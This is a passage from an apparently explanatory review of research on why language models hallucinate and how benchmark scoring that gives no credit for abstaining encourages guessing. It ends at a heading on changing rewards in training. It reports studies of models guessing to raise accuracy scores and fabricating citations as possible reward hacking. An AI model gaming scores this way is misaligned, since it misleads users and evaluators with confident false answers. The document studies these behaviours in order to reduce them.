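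One test question asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name the model did not recognise. Given only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with pickleball. When a user asked the question in a chat, it apologised and said that it could find no definitive record of him. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the difference to fine-tuning, and their analysis suggests that it works as follows:

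1. The format of a chat activates features that respond to almost any exchange between a user and the assistant. These activate a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default.
2. An unfamiliar name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates features specific to that person. These activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group.
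4. Once that group is suppressed, features related to sport and to Jordan determine the answer, "Basketball".

The mechanism fails when the name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. When the model was asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. The model declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study reporting these tests.

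The interventions mostly fit this explanation. Strengthening the "known answer" features made the model name an apparently random sport for Batkin, sometimes chess, and invent a paper for Batson. Weakening them in the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball", and weakening them enough in the Karpathy question made the model refuse. But strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it decline the question about Jordan. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, which suggested to Lindsey and colleagues that they had found only part of the mechanism.

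The evidence comes from a few prompts and one model. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are successes. But the findings agree with earlier work on Gemma 2, which found features for known and unknown entities and showed that these features affect refusals.

The Karpathy error also fits the comparison with exam students poorly. The mechanism responds to whether the name is familiar, not to whether the model has the particular fact. Karpathy's name suppressed the features that would have produced a refusal, so the error came from a faulty warning rather than from ignoring a strong one.

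### A warning that arrives too late

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, describe a different failure, in which the warning is present but too weak. They studied ten post-trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. Of the three question collections they used, one contains questions with no definite answer, and the other two include questions whose answer is missing from the supplied text.

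Nguyen and colleagues looked at each model's scores for the first token of its response. They took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest among tokens that begin an abstention:

margin = best answer score − best abstention score

A margin of zero or more favours answering. The sign of the margin matched the full response 97.6 per cent of the time. Answerable questions usually had higher margins than unanswerable ones, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but the margin was still zero or more for 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions.

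To find the responsible parts of each model, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to every component. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then applied pressure to open all the gates and, separately, to close them. Components whose gates resisted this pressure formed the "circuit", a median of 5.2 per cent of all components. Components that promoted abstention tended to lie in later layers than those that promoted answering, and often failed to reverse the preference that had built up by then.

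The researchers tested the circuit by removing and amplifying its components. Removing the abstention components flipped 17.1 per cent of decisions from abstaining to answering and 7.8 per cent the other way. Surprisingly, removing the answer-promoting components also made the models answer more often, and it reduced AUROC by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 for removing random components. The answer-promoting components therefore also carry much of the information that separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

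The table shows what happened when the researchers amplified each group up to threefold, and when they used a small separate classifier to decide from the circuit's activity whether the model should answer. The classifier's rate of false answers is calculated from its average accuracy of 81.4 per cent, assuming that half of the test questions were unanswerable, as the figures for the unchanged models imply.

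| Condition | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged models | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Answer-promoting components amplified | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstention components amplified | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Separate classifier decides | about 24.5% | 12.7% |

With the abstention components amplified, the model answered fewer unanswerable questions but declined more answerable ones, and the two error rates added up to about 61 or 62 per cent with or without amplification. Even when these components were amplified to a thousand times their normal strength, the model still answered some unanswerable questions. The classifier made much better decisions overall, but mostly by declining fewer answerable questions. It reduced answers to unanswerable ones by only about a sixth.

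Nguyen and colleagues' experiments support the claim that these models contain some information about unanswerability which their decisions do not fully use. This is narrower than their conclusion that hallucination is a failure of control, not of knowledge. An AUROC of 0.81 summarizes results across many questions and doesn't show that this information was present each time a model wrongly answered. The wording of a question may also reveal that it has no answer, and none of the eight methods in their main comparison relied on the wording alone. Most importantly, they acknowledge that they did not study false answers to answerable questions. Anyone who has the date can answer a question about X's birthday, so these results do not establish that a model registers that it lacks the date.

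### Confident errors that resemble recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, studied such questions and found a class of errors with almost no warning. They had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 sentences based on Wikidata, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". For each false completion, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's probabilities changed.

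A large change meant that the error depended on something the model had learned about the subject. For example, a model may give Chicago as Obama's birthplace instead of Honolulu because he has strong links with Chicago. A small change meant that the name contributed little, as when a model completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland" because it has no information about her.

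Cheang and colleagues then trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to separate errors from correct answers. For LLaMA-3-8B, probes that used the model's activations had AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93 on errors like Portland but only 0.58 to 0.69 on errors like Chicago, where 0.5 is chance. The probability of the answer, used without a probe, had AUROCs of 0.86 on the first group and 0.49 on the second. They conclude that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is drawing on learned associations, and that the same process can produce true and false answers.

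A model can also be confidently wrong about a question it is able to answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that open models answered correctly every time, then put them in new settings, such as a request from a child working on a school project. The models then got some of the questions wrong, and in 10 to 40 per cent of these errors their confidence exceeded the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Post-training made the problem worse. About 20 per cent of these errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral-7B, and of at least 0.9 in the post-trained version.

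Many of the same questions produced these errors in both settings tested, so the errors were not just noise. A follow-up paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), found that adjusting a model's activations corrected up to 22 per cent of the errors on questions it could otherwise answer, but fewer than 8 per cent of those on questions it could not. This supports the paper's distinction between facts a model fails to retrieve and facts it lacks. It also means methods that look only for low confidence will miss some retrieval errors.

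### Reading the question instead of the model

Even a successful probe may detect something other than a gap in the model's information. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes with classifiers that used only features of the prompt, such as its words, length and topic. The study tested three small models on 784 questions, some about events after the models' knowledge cutoff and others about obscure earlier facts.

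Qwen3-1.7B declined 147 questions, all about events after the cutoff. Nearly all the post-cutoff questions named a year. The model declined none of the obscure pre-cutoff questions, though it got about two-thirds of them wrong. It therefore seems to decline in response to a cue in the question, such as the year, rather than because it lacks the answer.

Activations still carried some extra information about what the model would do. In predicting whether Qwen would decline or give a wrong answer, they outperformed the best prompt-only classifier by 7.4 percentage points, and for Gemma 2 2B by 16.3 points. But when Kazei tried to predict whether Qwen's answer would be correct, the activations added at most 3 points, which was within the noise.

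Llama 3.2 3B was an exception. On two standard sets of trivia questions, its activations predicted correctness 21 to 25 points better than the prompt did, and most of the advantage remained when Kazei applied a probe trained on one set of questions to another. He notes that Llama 3's developers trained it to decline questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly, while the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such step. This is consistent with the idea that post-training can strengthen a model's internal signal that it doesn't know an answer, but comparing three models that differ in many other ways isn't enough to confirm it.

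Kazei also pushed Qwen's activations towards refusal. Most responses that had been false answers then began with the first word of a refusal, but only about a third became full refusals. Forcing the model to begin with that word had the same effect. Pushing the activations the other way turned most refusals into false answers but left correct answers intact. He infers that this part of the model controls how a response opens, not the facts behind it.

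Other comparisons also suggest that much of the signal is available from outside the model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues found in *Masked by Consensus* that, on standard tests, probes trained on a model's own activations predicted its correctness no better than probes trained on other models' activations. They suggest this is because models tend to get the same questions right and wrong. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that activations improved error detection only slightly once the detector had information from the output. AUROC rose by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions, and by less than 0.01 on a task where detection from the output alone was already nearly perfect.

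A signal that comes from the question can still be useful. If obscure names reliably lead to errors, a model could learn to abstain when a question contains one. But a rule based on obscure names would fail on a famous person's little-known paper, as it did for Karpathy. The signal also seems to differ between tasks. *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) found that models encode information about whether their answers are true, but that probes for this information generalize only between tasks that need similar skills.

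### How many hallucinations are guesses

Cheang and colleagues' counts allow a rough estimate of how many of small models' errors are guesses. LLaMA-3-8B produced 8,787 false completions, of which 7,381, or 84 per cent, depended little on the subject's name. For Mistral-7B, the share was 86 per cent. These errors are the most likely to be guesses, because probes detect them well.

The share is probably too high, however, because an error counted as dependent on the name only if it relied on the name more than the average correct answer did. An error could therefore rely on the name as much as many correct answers do and still count as independent. The share also varies with the subject's popularity. About 99 per cent of LLaMA's errors on the least popular subjects depended little on the name, compared with about 71 per cent on the most popular.

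A stricter test is whether a model can learn to act on the difference. When Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse questions that had led to errors of the Portland kind, it refused 82 per cent of new questions of that type and 28 per cent of those that had led to errors of the Chicago kind. Those rates imply that it would have refused about 73 per cent of all the questions it had answered wrongly. But the signal was noisy, because the model also refused 29.5 per cent of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

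When small models complete simple factual sentences, most of their false answers, perhaps seven in ten, can reasonably be called guesses. The share is probably higher for obscure subjects and lower for well-known ones. The estimate doesn't apply to the strongest current assistants. Many of their errors on encyclopaedic questions are failures to retrieve stored facts, and outside researchers can't examine their activations to see whether a warning was present.

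## Why later training leaves guessing in place

Developers often use post-training to teach models to decline questions. Anthropic's fine-tuning taught Claude 3.5 Haiku to decline questions about unfamiliar names. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) asked Alibaba's assistant version of Qwen3 4B for 500 biographies, and it declined 243 times. Pretraining explains where guessing comes from, but not why it persists after post-training, which can reduce it.

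Researchers have proposed three explanations. Developers may fine-tune models on facts the models didn't learn in pretraining, human raters may prefer confident answers, and most tests give no credit for declining to answer.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

A person who writes an example answer for fine-tuning usually knows the fact or has looked it up, but the model may never have learned it. Pretraining has the same mismatch between writer and model, but a fine-tuning example also shows how an assistant should respond to a question.

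Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the effect of fine-tuning on unknown facts, using a model from Google's PaLM 2 family. They asked the base model each question many times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the fine-tuned models on other questions. The models learned the unknown facts slowly, and their test accuracy fell roughly in proportion to how many they had learned. A model trained only on unknown facts scored about 38 per cent if training stopped at the best point, and about 26 per cent if training continued until the model had fitted all its examples.

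The choice of fine-tuning examples can teach a model to abstain. In another test, the model didn't know half of the training facts, and Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to questions about those facts with "I don't know". With the original answers, the model answered every test question, and its accuracy fell from 43 to 39 per cent as training continued. With the replacements, it declined about 40 per cent of the test questions and answered about 62 per cent of the rest correctly, however long training lasted.

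The experiment used a single model, which is now old. But Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They trained each model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts that it had reliably known before. In the smallest model, accuracy on these other facts peaked at 93 per cent while the model was learning the question format, then fell to 78 per cent as it learned the unknown facts. Without the unknown facts in training, accuracy stayed at about 96 per cent.

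Training a model on new facts can reduce its accuracy on facts it already knew. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that this happens because new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things. For example, learning that Bergadena, an invented city, is in Greece can make the model place Milan there too. They doubt that the cause is a learned habit of answering regardless of knowledge, because a model should develop that habit from any unknown fact. To test this, they trained a model on invented places and their supposed countries. Some places had names that resembled real cities, and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million invented places, the city-like names reduced accuracy on known facts by 39 percentage points, while the codes reduced it by no more than 4.

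These results are good evidence about forgetting, but they don't rule out a habit of answering without knowledge. Such a habit would show up on questions the model could never answer, such as X's birthday, and the test included only questions it could answer before fine-tuning.

Becker and colleagues' biographies test it better, because many of the 500 people are obscure. The researchers started with 3,468 human-written responses and split each into separate claims. They then questioned the base model, Qwen3 4B, about each claim that required knowledge, and removed the roughly 20 per cent it could not recall consistently. Another model rewrote the responses without those claims, or wrote a refusal if too little was left. The table compares this method with fine-tuning on the original responses and with an older method that removes claims to which the base model gives a low probability. The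 numbers of unsupported claims are calculated from the other figures.

| Fine-tuning data for Qwen3 4B | Biographies declined, of 500 | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
| Low-probability claims removed | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Unrecalled claims removed, some refusals added | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |

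Removing low-probability claims cut unsupported claims by about a third, with almost no loss of supported claims and no increase in refusals. This suggests that unfamiliar facts in the training data encourage fabrication. The last row shows a larger reduction, but the model also refused to write biographies for half of the people and made half as many supported claims. Becker and colleagues found that almost all of these refusals concerned people about whom the ordinary model had made false claims. But some of the rewritten training examples were refusals, so the last row combines the effects of removing unfamiliar facts and directly teaching the model to refuse. Even then, 44 per cent of the claims in the remaining biographies were unsupported, so unfamiliar training facts are probably only part of the explanation.

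### What raters and reward models prefer

After fine-tuning, developers often train a language model on human preferences. Raters compare pairs of responses, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, a program that predicts which response a person would prefer. The reward model then scores the language model's responses during reinforcement learning. If raters dislike expressions of doubt, this process will make the language model express less doubt.

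*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports evidence of a bias against hedging in both a reward model and human raters. The reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with words of certainty 0.82, and statements with hedges −1.86. Human raters also chose plain text slightly more often than text with words of certainty, so their bias was against hedging rather than in favour of emphatic confidence. Models trained on human preferences used more words of certainty than hedges, while base models and models fine-tuned only on instructions used more hedges.

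*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports a similar result for numerical confidence scores. Researchers attached different scores to identical responses, and the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the version with the higher confidence score, even when the response had been labelled the worse one in its original pair.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) sets out how a reward model should rank answers if it can tell which are right:

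plain correct ≥ hedged correct ≥ hedged wrong ≥ plain wrong

Every reward model in the study significantly preferred wrong answers without a hedge to wrong answers with one. The models' accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6 per cent when the correct answer contained a hedge. The researchers substantially reduced this bias against hedging in all the models, so developers who use human preferences don't have to accept it as fixed.

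A penalty on hedging can increase hallucination even if the model's underlying guesses stay the same, because it can turn "Perhaps 15 June" into "15 June". The bias against hedging would also help explain why reinforcement learning made GPT-4 less calibrated. However, these tests compared hedged answers with plain ones, and did not test whether a reward model scores a false birthday higher than "I don't know", which is the comparison that matters most for abstention.

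### Why abstaining never wins under binary grading

Kalai and colleagues put most of the blame on how developers and researchers score models. Binary grading gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Let p(r) be the probability that answer r is correct, given everything the model has to go on. Then:

1. The expected score of answer r is p(r), and the expected score of abstaining is 0.
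2. One of the finitely many possible answers must be correct, so p(r) is above 0 for at least one of them, and giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining.

The proof holds regardless of how the model works. A model that can search the web must still choose between guessing and abstaining when its search fails. But the proof assumes that the grader never accepts an abstention as correct, which is not true of every test. Some questions in the Bias Benchmark for QA, for example, describe a situation too vaguely to identify a culprit, and the correct option is that the answer is unknown.

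Suppose two models with the same information take a ten-question test. That information is enough to answer six of the questions. Two of the others are about which of two towns a person was born in, and the last two are about a stranger's birthday. One model abstains on all four, while the other guesses.

| Model | Expected correct answers | Expected wrong answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
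| Abstains when it lacks the answer | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Always answers | 7.01 | 2.99 | 0 |

The guessing model answers about 70 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 60 per cent for the model that made no errors. It therefore ranks first on accuracy, although about three in ten of its answers are false.

Almost all of its advantage comes from the two questions about towns. Guessing the two birthdays adds only about 0.005 points on average and produces almost two errors. The proof therefore shows that the incentive favors guessing, but not how strongly. On a test consisting only of strangers' birthdays, guessing would raise accuracy by just 0.27 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily hide. The incentive is much stronger when a question has few possible answers or the model has a partial clue.

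Gekhman and colleagues' experiment shows the same conflict in a real model. The version trained to say "I don't know" was right more often when it answered, but it got only about 36 per cent of all the test questions right. The version that always answered got up to 43 per cent right, so it would rank higher on accuracy.

### How common tests score "I don't know"

To find out how widespread binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks, or standard tests, from four influential leaderboards.

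| Benchmark | How it scores responses | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | Match with the correct answer | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Multiple choice or match with the correct answer | None |
| IFEval | Programs check whether the response follows instructions | None |
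| SWE-bench | Software tests check a proposed repair | None |
| WildBench | A language model grades on a ten-point scale | Partial |

Even the partial credit in WildBench may favour guessing. Under its grading instructions, a response that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a response with invented details. Several of the other benchmarks also use language models as graders, and these graders sometimes mark long wrong answers correct.

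Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 difficult questions from many fields, also measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues explain why this calibration score doesn't measure hallucination. A model that stated 0 per cent confidence in every answer would get a perfect score if all its answers were false and the worst possible score if they were all correct.

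Binary grading dominated the surveyed leaderboards in mid-2025, but the survey used a small sample chosen for influence. One of the four leaderboards stopped updating in 2025. Several of the tests also have little to do with missing facts. For instance, a failed software repair in SWE-bench is not usually a hallucination, although a model still gets no credit for reporting that it could not find a repair.

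Researchers have published many tests of hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more will not solve the problem. They contrast hallucination with chatbots' overuse of "Certainly" at the start of a response, which a single test could correct because dropping the word hardly affects scores on other tests. But declining to answer lowers a model's score on every accuracy test that contains questions it might guess correctly, so a developer who improves a model's result on one hallucination test may lose points on many other tests.

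### Two models with similar accuracy

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the effect with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They compare OpenAI's o4-mini, which almost always answers, with the newer GPT-5-mini, which often abstains. OpenAI's summary uses figures from the company's GPT-5 report, while the *Nature* version reports a new run.

| Source of results | Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
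|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's report on GPT-5 | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| OpenAI's report on GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| *Nature* version | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| *Nature* version | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

In both sets, o4-mini answers more questions correctly but makes about three times as many errors or more. In the *Nature* run, its accuracy was 4.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini's, and its error rate was 56 points higher. When GPT-5-mini answered, it was right about 43 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy came from abstaining rather than from having less knowledge, because it scored slightly higher when the prompt told both models to make their best guess.

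The comparison is a clear example of accuracy scores favouring the less reliable model, but it also counts against a strong version of Kalai and colleagues' claim. Although accuracy scores may discourage abstention, OpenAI still released GPT-5-mini, which abstained on more than half of the questions and had lower accuracy than the model before it.

### Inability or incentive: a test with fake citations

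A model may invent a reference because it can't retrieve a real one, because training has favoured responses that look well sourced, or for both reasons. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to separate these causes. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Here the goal is an answer with real sources, and the stand-in is an answer that looks well sourced.

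Naboulsi registered the predictions and methods before putting any questions to the models. The 900 questions covered US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine, with 300 in each of three groups:

- Known-real questions asked for well-known works that a capable model should be able to cite.
- Obscure-but-real questions asked for works that exist but have only 2 to 49 citations, so the model had probably not memorised them.
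- Unanswerable questions asked for works that do not exist, so any citation offered in answer would be fabricated.

Naboulsi reasoned that a model that fabricates only because it can't retrieve the work should behave similarly on unanswerable questions and on obscure but answerable ones, whereas its behaviour should differ between them if training rewards fabrication. Naboulsi's registered prediction was that post-training would increase fabrication most on the obscure questions, where the incentive to fabricate was expected to be greatest. Naboulsi also predicted that asking for citations would increase fabrication more in post-trained models than in base models.

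The main study used three open model families, two from the Tülu 3 series and one from OLMo 2. For each family, Naboulsi tested the base model and the versions saved after three successive stages of post-training, or twelve versions in total. Each version answered every question with four prompts, which produced 43,200 responses.

On the obscure-but-real questions, the estimated share of responses with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8 per cent in the base models to 56.7 per cent at the final stage of post-training. The odds of fabrication rose at a similar rate on the known-real questions. With each stage of training, they grew 1.09 times as fast on obscure questions as on known-real ones, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.98 to 1.21, which is compatible with no difference.

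This first test had only a 73 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Naboulsi raised that chance to 83 per cent by adding three more model versions, and the ratio became 0.93, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.01. The larger test did not support the prediction, and its estimate was slightly in the opposite direction.

The second prediction held. The table gives the estimated shares of responses with a fabricated citation in the original twelve versions.

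| Prompt | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 9.0% | 34.2% |
| Question with a request for at least two citations | 0.8% | 73.7% |

Requests for citations also tend to produce longer responses, which have more chances for error. To test whether length explained the increase, Naboulsi asked for responses of similar length without mentioning sources. The post-trained models fabricated citations in about 45 per cent of those responses, so length explains only a small part of it.

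The low figures for base models are not evidence of caution, because a model that doesn't cite anything can't fabricate a citation. Only 5.3 per cent of the OLMo base model's responses contained any citation, compared with 76 per cent for the final version. Qwen2.5-72B, the only base model among the three added versions, cited heavily, and its fabrication rate rose from 47.8 to 71.7 per cent when the prompt asked for citations. Including this model left a large difference between base and post-trained models but almost eliminated the fall among base models.

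The absolute rates are also approximate. An AI judge with web access decided whether most of the doubtful citations were real. In a check of 150 citations against the labels of one person, Naboulsi, the judge found 78 per cent of those labelled as fabricated, and 78 per cent of the citations it called fabricated had that label.

Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, such as their number and format, with no information on whether the works existed. It scored the post-trained response higher in 86 per cent of pairs. When both responses had the same number of citations, that share fell to about 52 per cent, close to chance. A rater who counted sources without checking them would therefore favour the models that fabricated more, though mainly because those models cited more.

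These results don't establish that a reward caused the fabrication. Post-trained models follow instructions better, so when a prompt asks for sources, they may supply sources even when they have none. Naboulsi acknowledges that the study can't distinguish this explanation from reward hacking because it never changed a reward during training.

The failed prediction is weaker evidence against Kalai and colleagues' account than it may seem. Binary grading rewards guessing on any question a model can't answer, and their proof doesn't imply that guessing should increase most for obscure works. A model that can't tell an obscure work from an invented one would also have no basis for treating the two differently.

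The timing of the increase is harder to explain by rewards. The odds of fabrication were about 10 times as high as in the base models after supervised fine-tuning on example responses, and about 17 times as high after training on preferences. They were still about 17 times as high after the final stage, which in the Tülu models was reinforcement learning with answers that a program could check. That stage is the closest to binary grading, but it added nothing measurable. Most of the increase therefore appeared while the models were learning to imitate answers, which fits the evidence on fine-tuning better than the evidence on rewards.

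### Objections to the incentive account

The most direct objection is that benchmark scores are not training rewards and can't themselves change a model's parameters. Kalai and colleagues accept in their summary for OpenAI that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". They reply that developers use the scores to choose training data, model designs and algorithms, so the scores are "effectively optimized throughout LLM development", in the words of the *Nature* version. If a developer tries ten training methods and keeps the one with the highest accuracy, a method that teaches abstention is at a disadvantage even though no training step penalised abstention. This is plausible, but the survey doesn't measure how much such choices affect hallucination.

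In some training, though, the reward is a binary score. Suppose reinforcement learning samples several responses to a question about X's birthday and makes those with above-average scores more likely. If every date is wrong, all the responses score 0, including any abstentions, and nothing changes. If one date is right, training makes that date more likely and the abstentions less likely. Ten guessed dates have about a 2.7 per cent chance of including the right one. The pressure is therefore weak for birthdays, but it is always against abstaining. It would be much stronger for the question about two towns, where almost any group of ten guesses would include a correct one.

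Another objection is that users may dislike abstention, so a company whose chatbot often says "I don't know" could lose customers to one that always answers, whatever the leaderboards reward. The raters' bias against hedges gives this some support, but customers, unlike paid raters, may later discover that an answer was false. OpenAI's published guidance for its models ranks a wrong answer below no answer, and GPT-5-mini's frequent abstentions suggest that a company can act on that ranking.

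Commercial pressure and leaderboards could both encourage guessing, and benchmark evidence can't show which matters more. If leaderboards are the main cause, giving models credit for abstaining should change how developers train them. If the main cause is commercial pressure to satisfy users' preferences, the same reform could change the rankings but leave the products much as they are.

Another defence of developers is that models abstain too rarely because they can't recognise what they don't know. Kalai and colleagues reply that knowing one's limits can be easier than knowing the answer. A small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows some has to work out how confident it should be. But large models usually have this kind of partial knowledge, and the signals of uncertainty that researchers have found inside models are often unreliable. Better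 incentives would therefore reduce guessing only as far as a model can tell which of its answers are doubtful.

Incentives may explain why guessing persists but not how it begins. Kalai and colleagues largely agree, since they attribute the first errors to pretraining and their persistence to evaluation. Naboulsi's results complicate this division because the base models seldom cited anything, and post-training taught them to offer sources without ensuring that the sources existed.

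## What happens when "I don't know" earns credit

If models guess because accuracy scores reward guessing, they should guess less when wrong answers lose points or saying "I don't know" earns points. Researchers have tested this by telling trained models how a test will score errors, and by changing the reward during training.

### How likely an answer must be

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

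p − L(1 − p)

This is higher than the score for abstaining only if

p > L/(1 + L)

The penalty therefore sets a confidence threshold, t = L/(1 + L), below which a model should abstain. The table applies this rule to two questions, which of two towns a person was born in and when a stranger's birthday is.

| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Answer only if more likely to be right than | Expected score for guessing between two towns | Expected score for guessing a birthday |
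|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.5 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | −0.99 |
| 3 | 75% | −1 | −2.99 |
| 9 | 90% | −4 | −8.97 |

A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving t points for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, for example, an answer is worth giving only if it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right, just as with a 3-point penalty for wrong answers.

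Even a tiny penalty for errors discourages the wildest guesses. Guessing a birthday lowers the expected score once the penalty exceeds 1/364 of a point, whereas guessing between two towns raises it until the penalty reaches 1. In the invented ten-question test from the previous section, the model that always answered beat the one that abstained on four questions, but a penalty of just over a third of a point would reverse their order. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini would overtake o4-mini at a penalty of about 0.08. With a penalty of 1, o4-mini would score −56 per cent and GPT-5-mini −5 per cent, so a program that answered nothing would beat both.

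### Stating the penalty in the question

Penalties for errors are an old idea. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state how the test scores errors and abstentions. They call such a question an open rubric. Most tests have closed rubrics, which apply any penalty only after the model has answered.

A closed-rubric penalty can still change which model ranks first, and so which one a developer chooses. But a model can't adjust to a penalty it has no information about. If it gives the same response whatever the penalty, it will abstain too often on a test that scores only accuracy or guess too often on one that deducts 9 points for each error. No single penalty suits every use either. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for a lift. An open rubric lets the same model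 guess on one test and abstain on another without losing points on either.

GPT-5-mini already does this to some extent. When it was prompted to make its best guess and told that only correct answers would earn credit, its abstentions on SimpleQA fell from 63.2 to 1.5 per cent of questions. Its correct answers rose from 16.0 to 21.8 per cent of all questions, while its wrong answers rose from 20.8 to 76.7 per cent. Only about 9 per cent of the additional answers were right, so most of its original abstentions were justified.

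The main weakness of open rubrics is that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure they want it to be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that closed rubrics could test whether a model can judge how serious an error would be. A model might also learn to abstain when a prompt contains a scoring rule but keep guessing in ordinary conversation. A rubric with only three outcomes also gives no separate credit for a hedged answer such as "probably June".

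### A consistency check on four models

To see which kind of test would encourage developers to reduce hallucination, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and the default settings for each model. The remedy had three steps:

1. The model answered the question twice, independently.
2. The same model received both answers and judged whether they were consistent.
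3. If they were, the system returned the first answer. Otherwise it returned "I don't know".

This check should catch many guesses about missing facts, because two random dates rarely match. The table shows each model's average score per question, first without the check and then with it. For the open rubrics, the prompt stated the credit for abstaining instead of the equivalent penalty.

| Model | Closed rubric, no penalty | Closed rubric, penalty of 1 | Open rubric, no penalty | Open rubric, penalty of 1 |
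|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the check lowered for every model. The difference between the first two columns is the share of wrong answers, which the check cut from about 28 to 9 per cent for Gemini, 44 to 14 for GPT-5, 47 to 15 for Grok and 30 to 20 for Claude. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject a method that removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models.

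With a penalty of 1, the check improved every score, even under a closed rubric, so most of the reversal comes from the penalty itself. Stating the penalty in the prompt had a separate effect. Without the check, it raised scores from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok, with smaller gains for the other two models. These gains came from the prompt alone, without retraining. The models also abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception.

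Abstaining is pointless under an open rubric with no penalty, so Kalai and colleagues changed the second step and had the model choose the better of its two answers. The small gains in that column therefore come from choosing between answers, not from abstaining. They do show that a system can stop abstaining when the rubric calls for guessing, but a developer who knew that a closed test scored only accuracy could have it do the same.

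Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. The models responded to the stated incentive, but not nearly enough. At a penalty of 3, the prompt told them to answer only when they were more than 75% confident, yet their negative scores mean that fewer than 75% of each model's answers were right.

### Changing the reward during training

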